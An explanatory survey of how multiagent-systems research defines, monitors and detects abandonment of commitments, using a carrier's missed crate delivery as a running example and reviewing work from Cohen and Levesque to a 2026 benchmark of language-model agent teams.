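A debtor abandons a commitment when it stops pursuing the consequent while the commitment still binds it. The carrier whose driver went home at 14:00 did this. A register can show which firm owes the crates at 14:00, but not whether anyone there is still working on the delivery. The table compares the carrier's case with seven others that are easily confused with it. In every case, the shop has paid by noon.

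| Case | What happens | Is the carrier still pursuing the delivery? | State of the commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Abandonment | At 14:00 the driver parks the van and goes home, and nobody plans another trip or tells the shop | No | Detached |
| Violation | The clock reaches 17:00 and the crates are not in the shop | Maybe | Violated |
| Cancellation | At 13:00 the carrier phones the shop and declares that it won't deliver | No | Violated |
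| Release | At 13:00 the shop tells the carrier that it no longer needs the crates, and the driver goes home | No | Terminated |
| Honest failure | The van leaves in good time, a landslide closes the road, and at 17:00 the driver is still looking for a way round | Yes | Violated |
| Suspension | The dispatcher puts the van on an urgent job until 15:00 and schedules the crates for after that | Yes, but not just now | Detached |
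| Delay | Loading takes longer than planned and the van leaves at 15:30 instead of 14:00 | Yes | Detached |
| Forgetting | The dispatcher's note of the order falls behind a desk and nobody remembers it | No | Detached |

The driver also goes home after a release or a cancellation, but in both cases the shop knows why. After a release there is no commitment left to abandon, and after a cancellation the shop has four hours to find another carrier. When a carrier abandons a commitment, it doesn't warn the shop.

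Suspension becomes abandonment if the dispatcher strikes the crates off the afternoon's schedule, even if no van moves. Forgetting is harder to distinguish from abandonment because it leaves the shop equally badly off. But nobody has decided to stop, so a phone call from the shop at 14:30 would probably get the van moving. A reminder is unlikely to help if the carrier has sold the afternoon to another customer. Some of the language models that Wei and colleagues tested also seemed to forget promises.

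Before the shop pays, the carrier has little to abandon. Under the rules that Telang and colleagues proposed for debtors in 2019, an agent adopts the goal of bringing about the consequent only once the commitment is detached, so the carrier may not yet have that goal at 10:00. But if it lends out all its vans for the day at that point, it should also cancel its offer. Otherwise the shop could pay at 11:50 for a delivery that the carrier can't make.

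Abandonment and violation can each occur without the other. The landslide causes a violation without abandonment. The driver who goes home at 14:00 abandons the delivery three hours before the commitment could be violated. If a rival's driver finds the crates and drops them at the shop at 16:00, the commitment is satisfied even though the carrier had given up on it. The carrier might also change its mind at 15:30 and send another van. Abandonment, unlike violation, can therefore be undone, which is a good reason not to add "abandoned" to the list of final states.

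A creditor benefits from detecting abandonment before the commitment becomes impossible to fulfil. *Using Sub-Optimal Plan Detection to Identify Commitment Abandonment in Discrete Environments* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) discusses trucks and aeroplanes that deliver goods under a joint plan. If a partner notices that a truck is driving away from its destination, it can warn the truck's operator, change its own plans or impose a sanction without waiting until the truck can no longer arrive on time.

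### Four candidate definitions

"Stops pursuing" needs a more exact definition, and there are at least four candidates. The debtor might abandon the commitment when it drops the goal of bringing about the consequent, when its behaviour no longer fits any reasonable plan for the consequent, when success becomes impossible, or when it switches to a plan for something else. The table applies each definition to six cases, in which the trip from depot to shop takes an hour.

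| What the carrier is doing | Dropped the goal? | Fits no reasonable plan? | Success impossible? | Switched plans? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At 14:30 the van leaves the direct road to refuel | No | No | No | No |
| The van carries crates for the shop and for a café, and goes to the café first | No | No | No | Yes, read literally |
| The loaded van stands in the yard until 15:50 | No | No | No | No |
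| At 14:00 the van sets off with the crates on a better-paid job three hours away; at 15:00 that job falls through, and the van turns back and reaches the shop at 16:40 | Yes, until 15:00 | Yes, until 15:00 | No | Yes, until 15:00 |
| The driver takes the usual route because the van has a tracker, but means to turn round at the last junction and report that the loading bay was shut | Yes | Not before the junction | No | Not before the junction |
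| The driver goes home at 14:00 and nobody plans another trip | Yes | Not before 16:00 | No | Unclear |

The weakest candidate definition is that a commitment is abandoned when it becomes impossible to fulfil. A detached commitment is violated as soon as its consequent can no longer come true, so nobody could abandon a commitment before violating it. The definition would also count a driver who was doing everything right as having abandoned a delivery if a fire destroyed ten irreplaceable crates in the van. A narrower version would count a commitment as abandoned when its particular debtor can no longer fulfil it. A carrier that sells its only van at 14:00 seems to have abandoned the delivery, but it may have hired a larger one that morning.

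Checking whether an agent's actions fit a reasonable plan is a better test, but the result depends on what the observer knows. The detour for fuel looks odd until the observer sees the fuel gauge, and the trip to the café looks odd until the observer hears about the café's order. Pereira and colleagues list other innocent reasons for unhelpful steps, including indecision and a poor planning method. A new driver who gets lost and circles the same roundabout three times fits no reasonable plan, but is plainly still trying to deliver. The test also misses real abandonment. Before 16:00, a carrier that has given up does nothing, but so does one that is waiting until the last hour to deliver, so doing nothing still fits a plan that gets the crates there on time.

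Pereira and colleagues informally define abandonment as switching plans. The debtor stops executing a plan that achieves the consequent and executes actions from another plan instead. The other plan may serve different goals, including the debtor's other commitments, as when two commitments conflict and the debtor gives up the less important one. Read literally, this definition includes debtors who haven't abandoned anything. A driver who leaves the ring road for the town road has switched plans but is still heading to the same destination, and the van with the café's crates alternates between two plans without giving up either. The definition also misses a swindler who takes the shop's money and never plans a delivery, because he has no plan to switch from. Pereira and colleagues themselves say only that unhelpful actions may indicate likely abandonment, and their formal version lets the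 creditor tolerate a certain share of them.

Defining abandonment as dropping the goal gives the expected answer in all six rows. It works well for the café because, in the 2019 model by Telang and colleagues, an agent with the goal of achieving two things together also has each of them as a goal. It does not work as well for debtors who never had the goal, such as the swindler, because they have no goal to drop. But if lacking the goal were enough, Singh's overbooked airline would abandon its passengers when it sold them the tickets. The airline differs from the swindler because it has an arrangement for seating as many of the people who turn up as it can.

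The goal definition therefore needs to be wider. A debtor pursues the consequent as long as it has some goal, plan or standing arrangement that would lead it to act when action is needed. The carrier waiting in the yard meets this condition, but the driver with the tracker doesn't, however well he drives. A forgetful dispatcher doesn't meet it either, and the only difference from a debtor who abandons the commitment is that the dispatcher never decided to stop. On this view, odd behaviour and changes of plan are evidence of abandonment, but they can mislead.

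### When an agent may drop a goal

Agents can't hold on to every goal for ever, so theorists have tried to state when it is rational to let one go. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), made these conditions the core of their account of intention: to specify when an agent can drop a goal is to specify how the agent is committed to it. Their central notion is the persistent goal. An agent has a persistent goal p if it believes that p is false now, wants p to be true eventually, and keeps wanting this until it comes to believe one of three things. Writing B for "the agent believes", □ for "always in the future" and m for the agent's motive, it keeps the goal until

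B(p) ∨ B(□¬p) ∨ B(¬m)

The carrier may drop the goal of delivering the crates when it believes that they have arrived, that they will never arrive on time, or that its reason for delivering them has gone. Rao and Georgeff (1991), in *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture*, call an agent's commitment "fanatical" if only a belief that the goal has been achieved or is impossible can end it, and "relativized" if other specified conditions can end it too.

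These conditions concern an agent's commitment to its own goals, and two of them fit badly with a commitment to somebody else. The driver may unload at the wrong shop and sincerely believe the job is done. By Cohen and Levesque's standard, the carrier has dropped its goal for a good reason, but the shop still has no crates and the commitment still binds. The condition about motive fits even worse. If the carrier only wanted the shop's money, its motive disappeared when the shop paid at 11:20. The carrier could then drop the goal without being irrational, which is what the shop wanted the commitment to prevent.

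Jennings argued for separating two things that the definition of a persistent goal combines: commitments, which are pledges, and conventions, which are rules for monitoring pledges as circumstances change. A convention specifies when an agent should reassess a commitment and what it should do then. He rewrote Cohen and Levesque's model as one convention among many, under which an agent that holds any of the three beliefs above should "consider dropping" the commitment. The separation answers a complaint that the original definition was circular. It also allows for an agent that Cohen and Levesque's logic excludes, one that goes on pursuing a goal it believes unattainable. To design such an agent, one changes only the convention, not the notion of commitment.

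A convention can also include duties to other agents. Durfee and Satinder Singh (no relation to Munindar Singh), in *Commitment Semantics for Sequential Decision Making Under Reward Uncertainty* (2015), cite Jennings among others for the convention that an agent that can't keep a commitment must tell the agents that depend on it. For the shop, this duty matters more than the three beliefs. If the carrier phones at 14:00, the shop can send its own van, whatever the carrier's reason for giving up. The call doesn't release the carrier from its commitment. The duty helps only if the debtor knows it has stopped and is willing to admit it, so it doesn't protect against forgetting or fraud.

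In the team version of the rules for dropping goals, an agent may drop its part of a joint goal if it believes that its part is unachievable, that the joint goal is no longer worth pursuing, or that others have dropped their parts. Durfee and Singh's deeper complaint is that these conditions, though logically reasonable, don't specify how an agent should act before one of them arises. If an agent must never risk making its part unachievable, it can't comply when every available action carries some such risk. It is also unclear whether an agent may let the others down because it has found a slightly more attractive goal. The condition about other agents doesn't help, because the first of them to drop out must have done so for one of the other two reasons.

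The rules about dropping goals don't cover the choices a debtor makes earlier. At 15:00 the carrier can send the crates in a sound van, or save money by using an old one that breaks down on every fourth trip. It picks the old van, which breaks down at 16:20 with no replacement in reach. The carrier now correctly believes that it can't deliver by 17:00, so it may drop the goal, and it phones the shop. It has followed every rule about dropping goals, and its only questionable choice was the van. Writing exceptions into the commitment doesn't solve the problem either. Durfee and Singh observe that an agent could commit to its part on condition that no better goal of its own comes up, which would make the commitment worthless. They propose judging the debtor by the policy it follows from the start.

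### Private goals and public commitments

A theory of abandonment has to describe the debtor's goal and its commitment side by side. Telang and colleagues do this in their 2019 article. They write a goal as G(x, s, f), where x is the agent, s is the condition under which the goal succeeds and f is the condition under which it fails. The carrier's goal might be

G(carrier, carrier has delivered ten crates by 17:00, van has broken down)

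The goal's success condition is the consequent of the commitment, but the goal and the commitment have separate life cycles. An agent can consider a goal privately before activating it, and can suspend or terminate it at any time. A commitment begins with a public act and is active from that moment.

The life cycle rules are mandatory and the same for every agent. They determine the result of each event. For example, when the shop pays, the commitment becomes detached, and when the carrier terminates its goal, the goal becomes terminated. Under an explicit clause, actions on goals do not change commitments, so the carrier still owes the same thing after the dispatcher gives up.

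The practical rules are optional patterns of sensible reasoning, and an agent's designer decides which to build in. In each cycle of deliberation, the agent applies at most one rule to any goal or commitment. Under the "entice" rule, for example, a carrier that wants the shop's money and can't get it alone makes an offer. Under "detach", the shop adopts the goal of paying.

When the shop pays at 11:20, the carrier's original goal succeeds and its commitment becomes detached, so it now owes the shop the crates. Abandonment is tempting at this point because the carrier already has what it wanted. Only the "deliver" rules lead it to load the van. Under these rules, the debtor of a detached commitment adopts goals that would satisfy that commitment. Telang and colleagues call an agent that reasons this way honest, but the mandatory rules do not make an agent honest.

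*Relating Goal and Commitment Semantics*, an earlier workshop paper by Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, has the simplest account of what a debtor can do when its goal has ended but its commitment hasn't. The debtor can "persist" by activating a new goal identical to the old one, or "give up" by cancelling the commitment. The 2019 article keeps both options in a different form. A debtor whose goals no longer suffice to bring about the consequent can adopt new ones or, if it has no such goal left, cancel and thereby violate the commitment. Telang and colleagues add that the debtor may be better off suffering the sanctions than delivering. The practical rules don't include keeping quiet, but an agent can always do so because it need not apply any of them.

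The workshop paper conjectured that agents who follow the rules end up with goals and commitments that match. The 2019 article corrects some of the rules and proves a result of this kind. It calls an agent's situation "coherent" if, among other things, every detached commitment has active goals behind it and no goal outlives the commitments it was meant to serve. The carrier's situation at 14:00, with a detached commitment and no goal, is incoherent. The theorem covers any history S₀, S₁, S₂, … of the whole system in which no agent keeps suspending and reviving one of its original goals for ever, and states that if Sᵢ is incoherent, some later Sⱼ is coherent. The proof assumes that agents eventually apply the rules that fit their situation and don't leave any goal or commitment unresolved for ever.

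The theorem guarantees that a mismatch between goal and commitment won't last, but it doesn't determine which of the two will change, so the shop may still not get what it was promised. The carrier can restore coherence by planning a new trip, but also by cancelling, or by doing nothing until 17:00. The commitment is then violated, so it is no longer a detached commitment without a goal, and that part of the incoherence is gone. The proof relies on this explicitly, since it says that if the debtor doesn't adopt a goal, the commitment must at some point leave the detached state. Telang and colleagues need stronger assumptions about the agents and their environment to show that everyone's original goals succeed.

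Suspension creates another gap. In the 2019 model, a debtor can make a commitment "pending" without the creditor's consent, and only a detached commitment can become violated. So if the carrier suspends the delivery at 13:00 and the deadline passes, the life cycle rules record no violation while the commitment is pending. The only safeguard is the assumption that no commitment stays pending forever. *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2021) removed the pending state. There, a goal or commitment counts as suspended when the agent applies no practical rule to it, and as reactivated when the agent next applies one. This closes the loophole, but it also means that at 14:30 a suspended delivery and an abandoned one can be identical in the model, differing only in whether the carrier will return to the delivery later.

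### When a lapse is not a breach

Some promises are to keep a condition going. A gardener commits to keeping a lawn green, or a manufacturer to keeping an airline's engines running. Earlier work treated such a promise as an ordinary commitment to the consequent "always p", which is violated the first time p is false. But lawns turn brown in a dry week and engines wear out, and the contract is precisely about putting this right. A homeowner who misses a mortgage payment may likewise make it up later, with some penalty. In their 2023 article, Telang and colleagues therefore define a separate kind, the maintenance commitment:

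S(debtor, creditor, antecedent, maintenance condition, discharge condition, failure condition)

Once the antecedent holds, the debtor must sustain the maintenance condition until the discharge condition comes true. If the carrier commits to keeping at least ten crates in the shop's storeroom until the end of the month, the commitment might be

S(carrier, shop, shop has paid the fee, ten crates or more in stock, month has ended, storeroom is empty)

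If the stock falls to seven on Tuesday, the commitment moves from "detached" to "sustain", where the carrier has to restore the condition. When a van brings more crates on Wednesday, the commitment returns to "detached". It is violated only if the storeroom runs empty or the carrier cancels after the shop has paid.

The 2021 version had no failure condition. A commitment was violated when its maintenance condition was false and the debtor predicted that it could not restore that condition. A gardener who was unreasonably hopeful about a dead lawn would not have been in breach, and the homeowner could not have known when the gardener lost hope. A stated failure condition gives both parties something to check. The 2023 formal rules still update each agent's record according to its beliefs, but Telang and colleagues assume that the debtor and creditor observe the same facts and agree on the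 commitment's state.

Tolerance for lapses makes it easier to abandon a maintenance commitment without violating it. On Tuesday evening, a carrier that is loading a van and one that has lost interest have commitments in the same state. The 2023 rules set no time limit for the repair, and meeting the discharge condition satisfies the commitment even if the maintenance condition is false at that moment. A gardener could let the lawn turn brown in June, never return, and still satisfy the commitment when the contract ends in December, as long as the lawn hadn't died. The parties can prevent this by making "brown for more than two weeks" a failure condition or by requiring a green lawn at the end, much as one of the examples by Telang and colleagues requires both the end of the year and a lawn free of weeds.

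The shop could protect its ordinary delivery in the same way, by asking the carrier for a second commitment to keep the crates within an hour's drive of the shop from 14:00 onwards. A van that left on a job three hours away would then breach this second commitment well before 17:00. But the carrier would lose some of the freedom to plan the afternoon that the original commitment had left it.

### A private fact or a public status?

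If abandonment means having no goal, plan or arrangement left, it depends on the debtor's internal state. Researchers adopted social commitments largely to avoid relying on such states, so it is fair to ask whether abandonment should instead be a public status, like "violated".

Jennings gives the best argument that abandonment is a private fact, although he was writing about coordination. He argued that an outside observer cannot, in general, tell from behaviour alone whether agents have coordinated their actions. In an example he takes from the philosopher John Searle, people in a park run to the same tree. They may each be sheltering from a sudden downpour, or they may be dancers whose choreography ends there. Because the same movements can serve different aims, Jennings concluded that coordination is best studied through agents' mental states. The same reasoning applies to a delivery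 van that turns off the direct road at 14:30. A carrier fetching fuel and one that has quit can follow the same route for several minutes, but only the second has abandoned the delivery. This difference in aims also determines what will happen next, which is what the shop most wants to know.

The argument for a public status starts from the consequences of abandoning a commitment. The shop may want to hire another carrier at the first one's expense, or the exchange may want to lower the carrier's rating. Singh values commitments because they give a neutral basis for judging compliance. A penalty that depended on the dispatcher's state of mind at 14:00 would lack that basis, because the carrier could always claim it had been about to send another van.

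Singh's example of a paramedic suggests what a public standard could look like. A paramedic who gives a collapsed patient the recommended drug in the specified amount has done the right thing, even if the patient dies. The organisation can judge whether the paramedic followed the procedure without knowing the outcome or what the paramedic was thinking. A freight exchange could similarly adopt a rule that if a van hasn't left by 15:45 and the carrier doesn't answer a query within ten minutes, the shop may treat the delivery as abandoned. This rule will sometimes wrongly count an honest carrier with a broken phone as having abandoned a delivery, and miss a dishonest carrier that answers promptly. The exchange may accept these errors because everyone can apply the rule.

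Whether an agent has privately dropped a goal is harder to establish for a firm than Jennings's example of the dancers suggests. Singh notes that a corporation can act as a single agent towards outsiders while consisting of several agents. The dispatcher may delete the job at 14:00 while the driver, who hasn't looked at the screen, is already on the road and delivers at 16:40. Whether the carrier abandoned the delivery in between depends on whose goals count as the firm's, and a public rule would settle that more easily than trying to determine the firm's state of mind.

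Even so, it is better to keep "abandoned" for what the debtor has done and to let a public rule determine when the creditor may act as if the debtor had done it. If the exchange's public rule defined abandonment, the honest carrier with the broken phone would have abandoned the delivery while its driver was on the way, and nobody could say that the rule was wrong. Pereira and colleagues in effect make this distinction. They accept that an observer has no access to the debtor's internal state, and they describe the creditor's tolerance for unhelpful steps as a subjective measure of patience. A patient shop and an impatient one could therefore watch the same van leave the direct road at 14:30, and only the impatient one would start phoning other carriers.

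## What the creditor must be able to observe

Creditors often have much less evidence than a shop that sees the van leave the direct road. Suppose the carrier also commits to keeping the crates below 8°C on the way, but the shop has no thermometer in the van. The driver could save fuel by switching off the cooling for an hour, and the shop would never find out. The carrier would have violated its commitment, but the shop wouldn't know to complain, claim a penalty or avoid this carrier next time. The promise therefore gives the shop little extra reason to trust the driver. An honest carrier also gains little from making the promise, because it can't prove that it kept the crates cold.

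*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats ease of verification as a basic property of any delegated task. The delegator does not need to trust the delegatee if the result is easy to verify, as a mathematical proof can be. For work that is hard to verify, such as open-ended research, it needs either a delegatee it trusts highly or resource-intensive oversight.

The shop might observe the outcome, the messages that change the commitment, or the carrier's steps toward delivery. The outcome, ten crates in the storeroom, shows whether the carrier has delivered, but it comes last. Messages such as the offer and a release show whether the carrier owes anything. An empty storeroom at 17:00 is not a breach if the shop released the carrier at 13:00. Steps such as loading the van are often the only early evidence, but they are the hardest to interpret.

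For example, a van on the ring road may be carrying the café's crates and not the shop's. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) similarly proves that when AI agents act for other people, audit logs and traces of cause and effect are not enough, in general, to work out which delegation an action belonged to. It proposes recording who authorised what alongside what the agents did. Such records still wouldn't reveal intent, because an action inserted by an attacker would count as part of the delegation under which it ran.

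### Who sees the delivery

*Composing and Verifying Commitment-Based Multiagent Protocols* (Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues, 2015) requires a protocol to ensure that whenever a creditor can tell that a commitment to it exists, it can also tell whether that commitment was satisfied, expired or violated, using only events it can observe. The requirement applies to the protocol, not the debtor's honesty, so a protocol can meet it even if a debtor, such as a carrier, never delivers.

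A purchase over a counter meets the requirement. The shopkeeper commits to hand over the goods if the client pays, and both see the money and the goods change hands.

Home delivery fails the strict version, which requires the debtor to see these events too. Suppose a client pays a shopkeeper, and a courier brings the goods to the client's door. The client, who is the creditor, sees the goods arrive and knows that the shopkeeper has kept the commitment. The shopkeeper doesn't see the delivery, and so doesn't know whether the debt still exists. If a shop instead pays a carrier to deliver to the shop's customer, the shop is the creditor, and it is the one that can't see whether the goods arrived.

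Baldoni and colleagues propose the repair that parcel firms use. A courier who reports a delivery through a tracking service makes a dialectical commitment, and is liable if the report is false. The parties agree in advance to treat such a report as if they had seen the delivery themselves. An algorithm adds these reports to a protocol. It finds each relevant event that some participant can't see, and gives a participant who can see it a message to send to the others. The resulting protocol meets a weaker requirement, under which the creditor accepts that the consequent has come about and the debtor accepts that the antecedent has. This works only if some participant sees each such event and everyone accepts the reports.

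The weaker requirement allows a commitment to count as satisfied when it isn't. If the carrier's driver falsely claims to have delivered to the shop's customer, the shop's records will show the commitment as satisfied until the customer complains.

Baldoni and colleagues also prove that two protocols can each meet the requirement but fail it when combined. The client and the shopkeeper can both see a payment at the counter, and the client and the courier can both see a parcel handed over at the door. In the combined protocol, the shopkeeper's commitment depends on an event at the door, which the shopkeeper isn't there to see, so checking each link of a supply chain separately is not enough.

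### When messages cross

Two agents may receive the same messages in different orders. Chopra and Singh (2009), in *Multiagent Commitment Alignment*, call agents aligned if the debtor infers every commitment that the creditor infers. The creditor need not infer every commitment that the debtor infers, because no one is let down if a carrier thinks it owes crates that nobody expects.

The carrier and the shop can become misaligned within minutes:

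1. At 9:00 the carrier sends its offer. The shop receives it, and both infer the conditional commitment.
2. At 11:19 the carrier sends a cancellation.
3. At 11:20 the shop, which hasn't received the cancellation, pays. It infers that the carrier now owes the crates outright.
4. At 11:21 the cancellation reaches the shop. The shop ignores it, because it withdraws an offer that the shop has already taken up.
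5. At 11:22 the payment reaches the carrier. The carrier considers it late, because it has already withdrawn the offer.

The shop now expects ten crates and the carrier doesn't intend to bring any, although neither has lied or misread a message. A release can't cross a payment in this way, because the shop sends both, but it can cross a repeated offer. If the carrier hears nothing and sends its offer again while the shop's rejection is on its way, the carrier sees the rejection last and the shop sees the offer last, so the shop may think the offer is still open.

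Making every message wait for an acknowledgment would mean that the carrier needs the shop's approval to cancel. Chopra and Singh instead change what the messages do. A repeated offer has no effect if the same commitment, or a stronger one, has existed before, so it doesn't revive a commitment the shop rejected. The protocol must also specify in advance whether a cancellation or a payment takes precedence when the two cross. If the payment does, the carrier must send a new message creating the unconditional commitment when the money arrives. If the cancellation does, the shop must release the carrier when the cancellation arrives. Chopra and Singh see no fundamental reason to prefer one to the other.

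The creditor must also tell the debtor when the antecedent comes true, and the debtor must tell the creditor when the consequent does. Chopra and Singh prove that agents who follow these rules are aligned whenever they have sent all the required notices and no message is still in transit. They do not consider cheating. If a payment takes priority over a cancellation when the two messages cross, a shop could read the cancellation first, pay anyway and pretend that the messages had crossed.

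Six years later, *Generalized Commitment Alignment* (Chopra and Singh, 2015) criticised these rules as too restrictive for practical use. The rules required messages between two agents to arrive in the order they were sent. They guaranteed agreement only when no message was in transit, which may never happen in a busy system. They also combined all the commitments between the same two agents. Suppose the carrier has separately offered ten crates and five pallets, and it cancels the pallets just as the shop pays for both. The shop's two claims combine into one stronger claim. If cancellations take precedence over payments, the shop must release the carrier from the combined claim, and it loses the crates as well.

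The revision gives every commitment a transaction identifier. A cancellation or release permanently ends everything in its transaction, so the carrier needs a new identifier to make the same offer again. The order in which messages arrive therefore no longer matters. If the shop pays and then releases the carrier, but the release arrives before the payment, both still conclude that no commitment remains. The revision also removes the rule about which message takes precedence. In the numbered example, the shop gives up its claim when the cancellation arrives, even though it has paid.

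This produces agreement at the shop's expense. The outcome would be the same if the carrier had received the money at 11:20 and cancelled at 13:00. Both parties would infer that no commitment holds, although the cancellation would be a violation in the life cycle of Telang and colleagues. Alignment is agreement about which commitments exist, so aligned parties may still disagree about who is at fault and who should keep the money. A refund promise in the same transaction would disappear too, so the shop would need one under a separate identifier.

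### Computing the state from a log

Once a party has a log of events, software can work out the state of each commitment. *Representing and monitoring social commitments using the event calculus* (Chesani, Mello and colleagues, 2012) presents a monitor that does this as events arrive. The event calculus is a logic for deriving what is true at each moment from a list of dated events. A fact that holds over a stretch of time is called a "fluent". Once an event starts a fluent, it continues until another event ends it.

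In this monitor, the state of a commitment is a fluent. When the shop pays at 11:20, the payment ends the conditional commitment and starts an unconditional one, C, to deliver by 17:00. A delivery by then changes the state of C from active to satisfied. Otherwise the following rule applies, in which the underscore stands for any event at all:

```
initiates(_, state(C, violated), T) ← active(C, T), T > 17:00
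```

If any event occurs after 17:00 while commitment C is still active, C becomes violated. This rule needs an event to trigger it, so if nothing happens after 17:00, the monitor continues to show C as active. Chesani and colleagues suggest scheduling an artificial "alarm" event for the first moment after the deadline.

In the worked example, a rental car breaks down on day 13, and the agency replaces it on day 18, three days after the deadline. The monitor marks the agency's commitment to replace the car as violated and creates a new commitment for the agency to pay the customer $60, or $20 for each day of delay.

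The monitor can wrongly report a violation when the debtor delivers before the creditor pays. Suppose the driver unloads all ten crates at 10:30 and the shop pays at 11:20. Under the life cycle described earlier, the commitment is satisfied at 10:30. But Chesani and colleagues count only deliveries made after the unconditional commitment begins, so their monitor would show a violation after 17:00 even though all ten crates are in the storeroom. They call this a limitation of the current version and describe how to change the rules. They also assume that no two events happen at the same moment, because they doubt that a single rule for simultaneous events, such as a cancellation and a delivery, would suit every application.

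The monitor was fast enough for a modest business. On a laptop, it processed 6,000 events from 200 car rentals in under five minutes, and the slowest event took 294 milliseconds. Making the contract fifty times longer had no significant effect. Increasing the number of cars from 200 to 20,000 raised the slowest time to about 2.5 seconds. The monitor never discards old events, so each new event tends to take longer to process than the last.

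Cupid, the language by Chopra and Singh, computes the same states from ordinary database tables. The carrier's commitment would look like this, with clock times in place of the whole numbers that Cupid uses:

```
commitment TenCrates carrier to shop
create Offer
detach Payment [ , 12:00]
discharge Delivery [ , 17:00]
```

Offer, Payment and Delivery are tables in which each row records one event and its time. Cupid translates the specification into a query for each state. The query for violated commitments is

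(Offer ⊓ Payment[0, 12:00]) ⊖ Delivery[0, 17:00]

where ⊓ means "and" and ⊖ means "without". It finds each offer with a payment before noon and removes those with a delivery before 17:00. One query therefore finds every broken promise of this type, whether the shop has placed one order or a thousand. Payments and deliveries must carry the number of the offer they belong to. Without it, no payment can match an offer, and the query will never find anything.

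Suppose a condition requires a delivery row to show ten crates. If the carrier brings six at 15:00 and four at 16:00, neither row meets the condition, and Cupid cannot add them up. The shop should therefore record a delivery only when the tenth crate has arrived. Cupid excludes the end of a time interval, whereas the event-calculus monitor includes it. If the tenth crate arrives exactly at the 17:00 deadline, the carrier is late under Cupid but on time under the monitor.

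Each Cupid query runs on a single agent's database. The shop and the carrier can run the same query and get different answers if the payment appears in only one of their databases, so they still need rules for keeping each other informed.

At 14:00 the driver has gone home, but neither tool can show the shop this. The event-calculus monitor shows an active commitment. Cupid lists the commitment as detached and reports no violation. Both results would be the same if the van were five minutes from the shop. The shop could log the driver's departure, but no rule would use that event because it isn't part of the commitment's antecedent or consequent.

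A second commitment, such as the one to keep the crates within an hour's drive of the shop, would give an earlier warning. The monitor by Chesani and colleagues would record a violation as soon as a logged event showed the crates further away. Without a second commitment, the shop has to draw its own conclusions from the carrier's steps.

### Giving the creditor a duty to look

In the standard model, the shop can ignore its delivery until 17:00 and do no wrong. Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Responsibility-Centered Coordination Mechanism for Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems*, change this. In their mechanism, called RCM, an agent that delegates a task must monitor it, verify the result and intervene if something threatens it. The duty lasts until the commitment ends. Each delegation has a record:

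C(i→j) = ⟨d, s, ρ⟩

Here i is the delegator (the creditor) and j is the delegatee (the debtor). The specification d contains an identifier, a version number, the requested outcome and the terms, such as the deadline, the budget and what counts as completion. The state is s, and ρ lists each party's responsibilities in that state. This record has two parties, unlike the ledgers that language models kept for themselves in the tests by Wei and colleagues, and new terms take effect only when both agree.

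A record can have nine states. It starts as "requested", when the delegatee owes nothing, and moves to "agreed", "detached" and "executing". It ends as "discharged", "violated", "cancelled", "released" or "expired". Some of these names have unusual meanings. "Cancelled" means the delegator ended the commitment, and "discharged" means the delegator has checked the evidence and accepted it. So if a subcontractor delivers ten crates and the carrier never checks, the commitment is satisfied in Singh's sense, but the record isn't discharged.

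Links between the records show which commitments support which others. Suppose the carrier has hired a second carrier, whose van breaks down. The second carrier tells the first, which closes that commitment and hires a third carrier. The shop needs to know only if this affects its delivery. If the shop releases the first carrier, the first carrier can release its subcontractor. Each agent sees only its own commitments and their links, so nobody needs to see the whole chain. But each agent depends on the next agent in the chain to report problems.

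Nguyen and colleagues tested RCM on teams of sixteen language-model agents and compared it with ten other ways of organising a team. They used the small open model Qwen3-4B and the larger GPT-5.4, and ran each set-up three times. The most relevant tests were Claw-Eval, which includes deliberate tool failures, and Claw-Eval-Live, which is based on current business workflows. The researchers divided the software tools among the agents at random so that no agent could finish a task alone.

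On Claw-Eval, RCM scored 63.0 out of 100 with Qwen3-4B, compared with 44.3 for the best rival, and 72.8 with GPT-5.4, compared with 66.5. On Claw-Eval-Live, it led by 1.9 points with Qwen3-4B and 7.5 with GPT-5.4. With GPT-5.4, it had no advantage over the best rivals on mathematics and coding tests that one agent can do alone, which suggests that the benefit comes from better coordination.

In tests on Claw-Eval with GPT-5.4, agents using RCM reported every failure and changed their actions after 99% of them, and 67% of those changes solved or bypassed the problem. Agents using AgentVerse, the best rival overall, reported 96% of failures and changed their actions after 96%, but only 41% of those changes worked. For AutoGen, another rival, 64% worked, but its results varied so much between runs that RCM's lead on this measure is uncertain. Each method was scored only on the failures its own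 agents encountered, so the percentages don't describe the same set of problems.

The "responsibility score" is the average of these three figures and the share of the work completed. It was 82.8 for RCM and 72.6 for AgentVerse. Nguyen and colleagues report that methods with higher responsibility scores also did better on the tasks, but some of that correlation arises because completed work counts towards both scores.

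To see which parts of RCM mattered, they removed them one at a time, again using GPT-5.4 on Claw-Eval.

| Version of RCM | Task score | Responsibility score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 72.8 | 82.8 |
| No explicit duties for the delegator | 60.4 | 68.5 |
| No explicit duties for the delegatee | 50.4 | 65.0 |
| No commitment states | 56.6 | 47.8 |
| No links between commitments | 60.8 | 68.9 |
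| No standard messages | 46.7 | 69.3 |
| Task goes first to the most relevant agent, not to all | 61.5 | 73.9 |

Removing the delegator's duties lowered the task score by 12 points, which is good evidence that a creditor's monitoring helps. Removing the delegatee's duties lowered it by even more. The comparison with other methods is weaker, though, because RCM's lead also depends on giving the task to the whole team. When only one agent received the task at first (last row), RCM scored less than AgentVerse's 66.5.

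In a separate test, the researchers used RCM's monitoring to detect harmful behaviour in records of agents' actions. The monitoring raised Qwen3-4B's F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, from 25.5 to 73.8 out of 100. This comparison is fair because both scores come from the same model. The researchers also had the monitor identify which agent caused a failure and at which step. With GPT-5.4, it beat the best rival by about 10 points on average, but they didn't test GPT-5.4 without RCM, so the gain may come from the better model.

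The responsibility scores were based only on explicit failures, such as an error code, a timeout or an item marked "out of stock". So they don't measure how well a delegator would notice that a delegatee had stopped work without any such signal, as the carrier did when its driver went home.

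## Detecting abandonment from the debtor's steps

If a debtor stops work without an error message or a cancellation, the creditor can only infer the abandonment from the debtor's actions. Pereira and colleagues wrote software that does this using automated planning, the branch of computer science concerned with finding sequences of actions that lead from one state of the world to another. The software checks each of the debtor's actions, marks the unhelpful ones, and reports abandonment when it has marked too many.

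### A commitment as a planning problem

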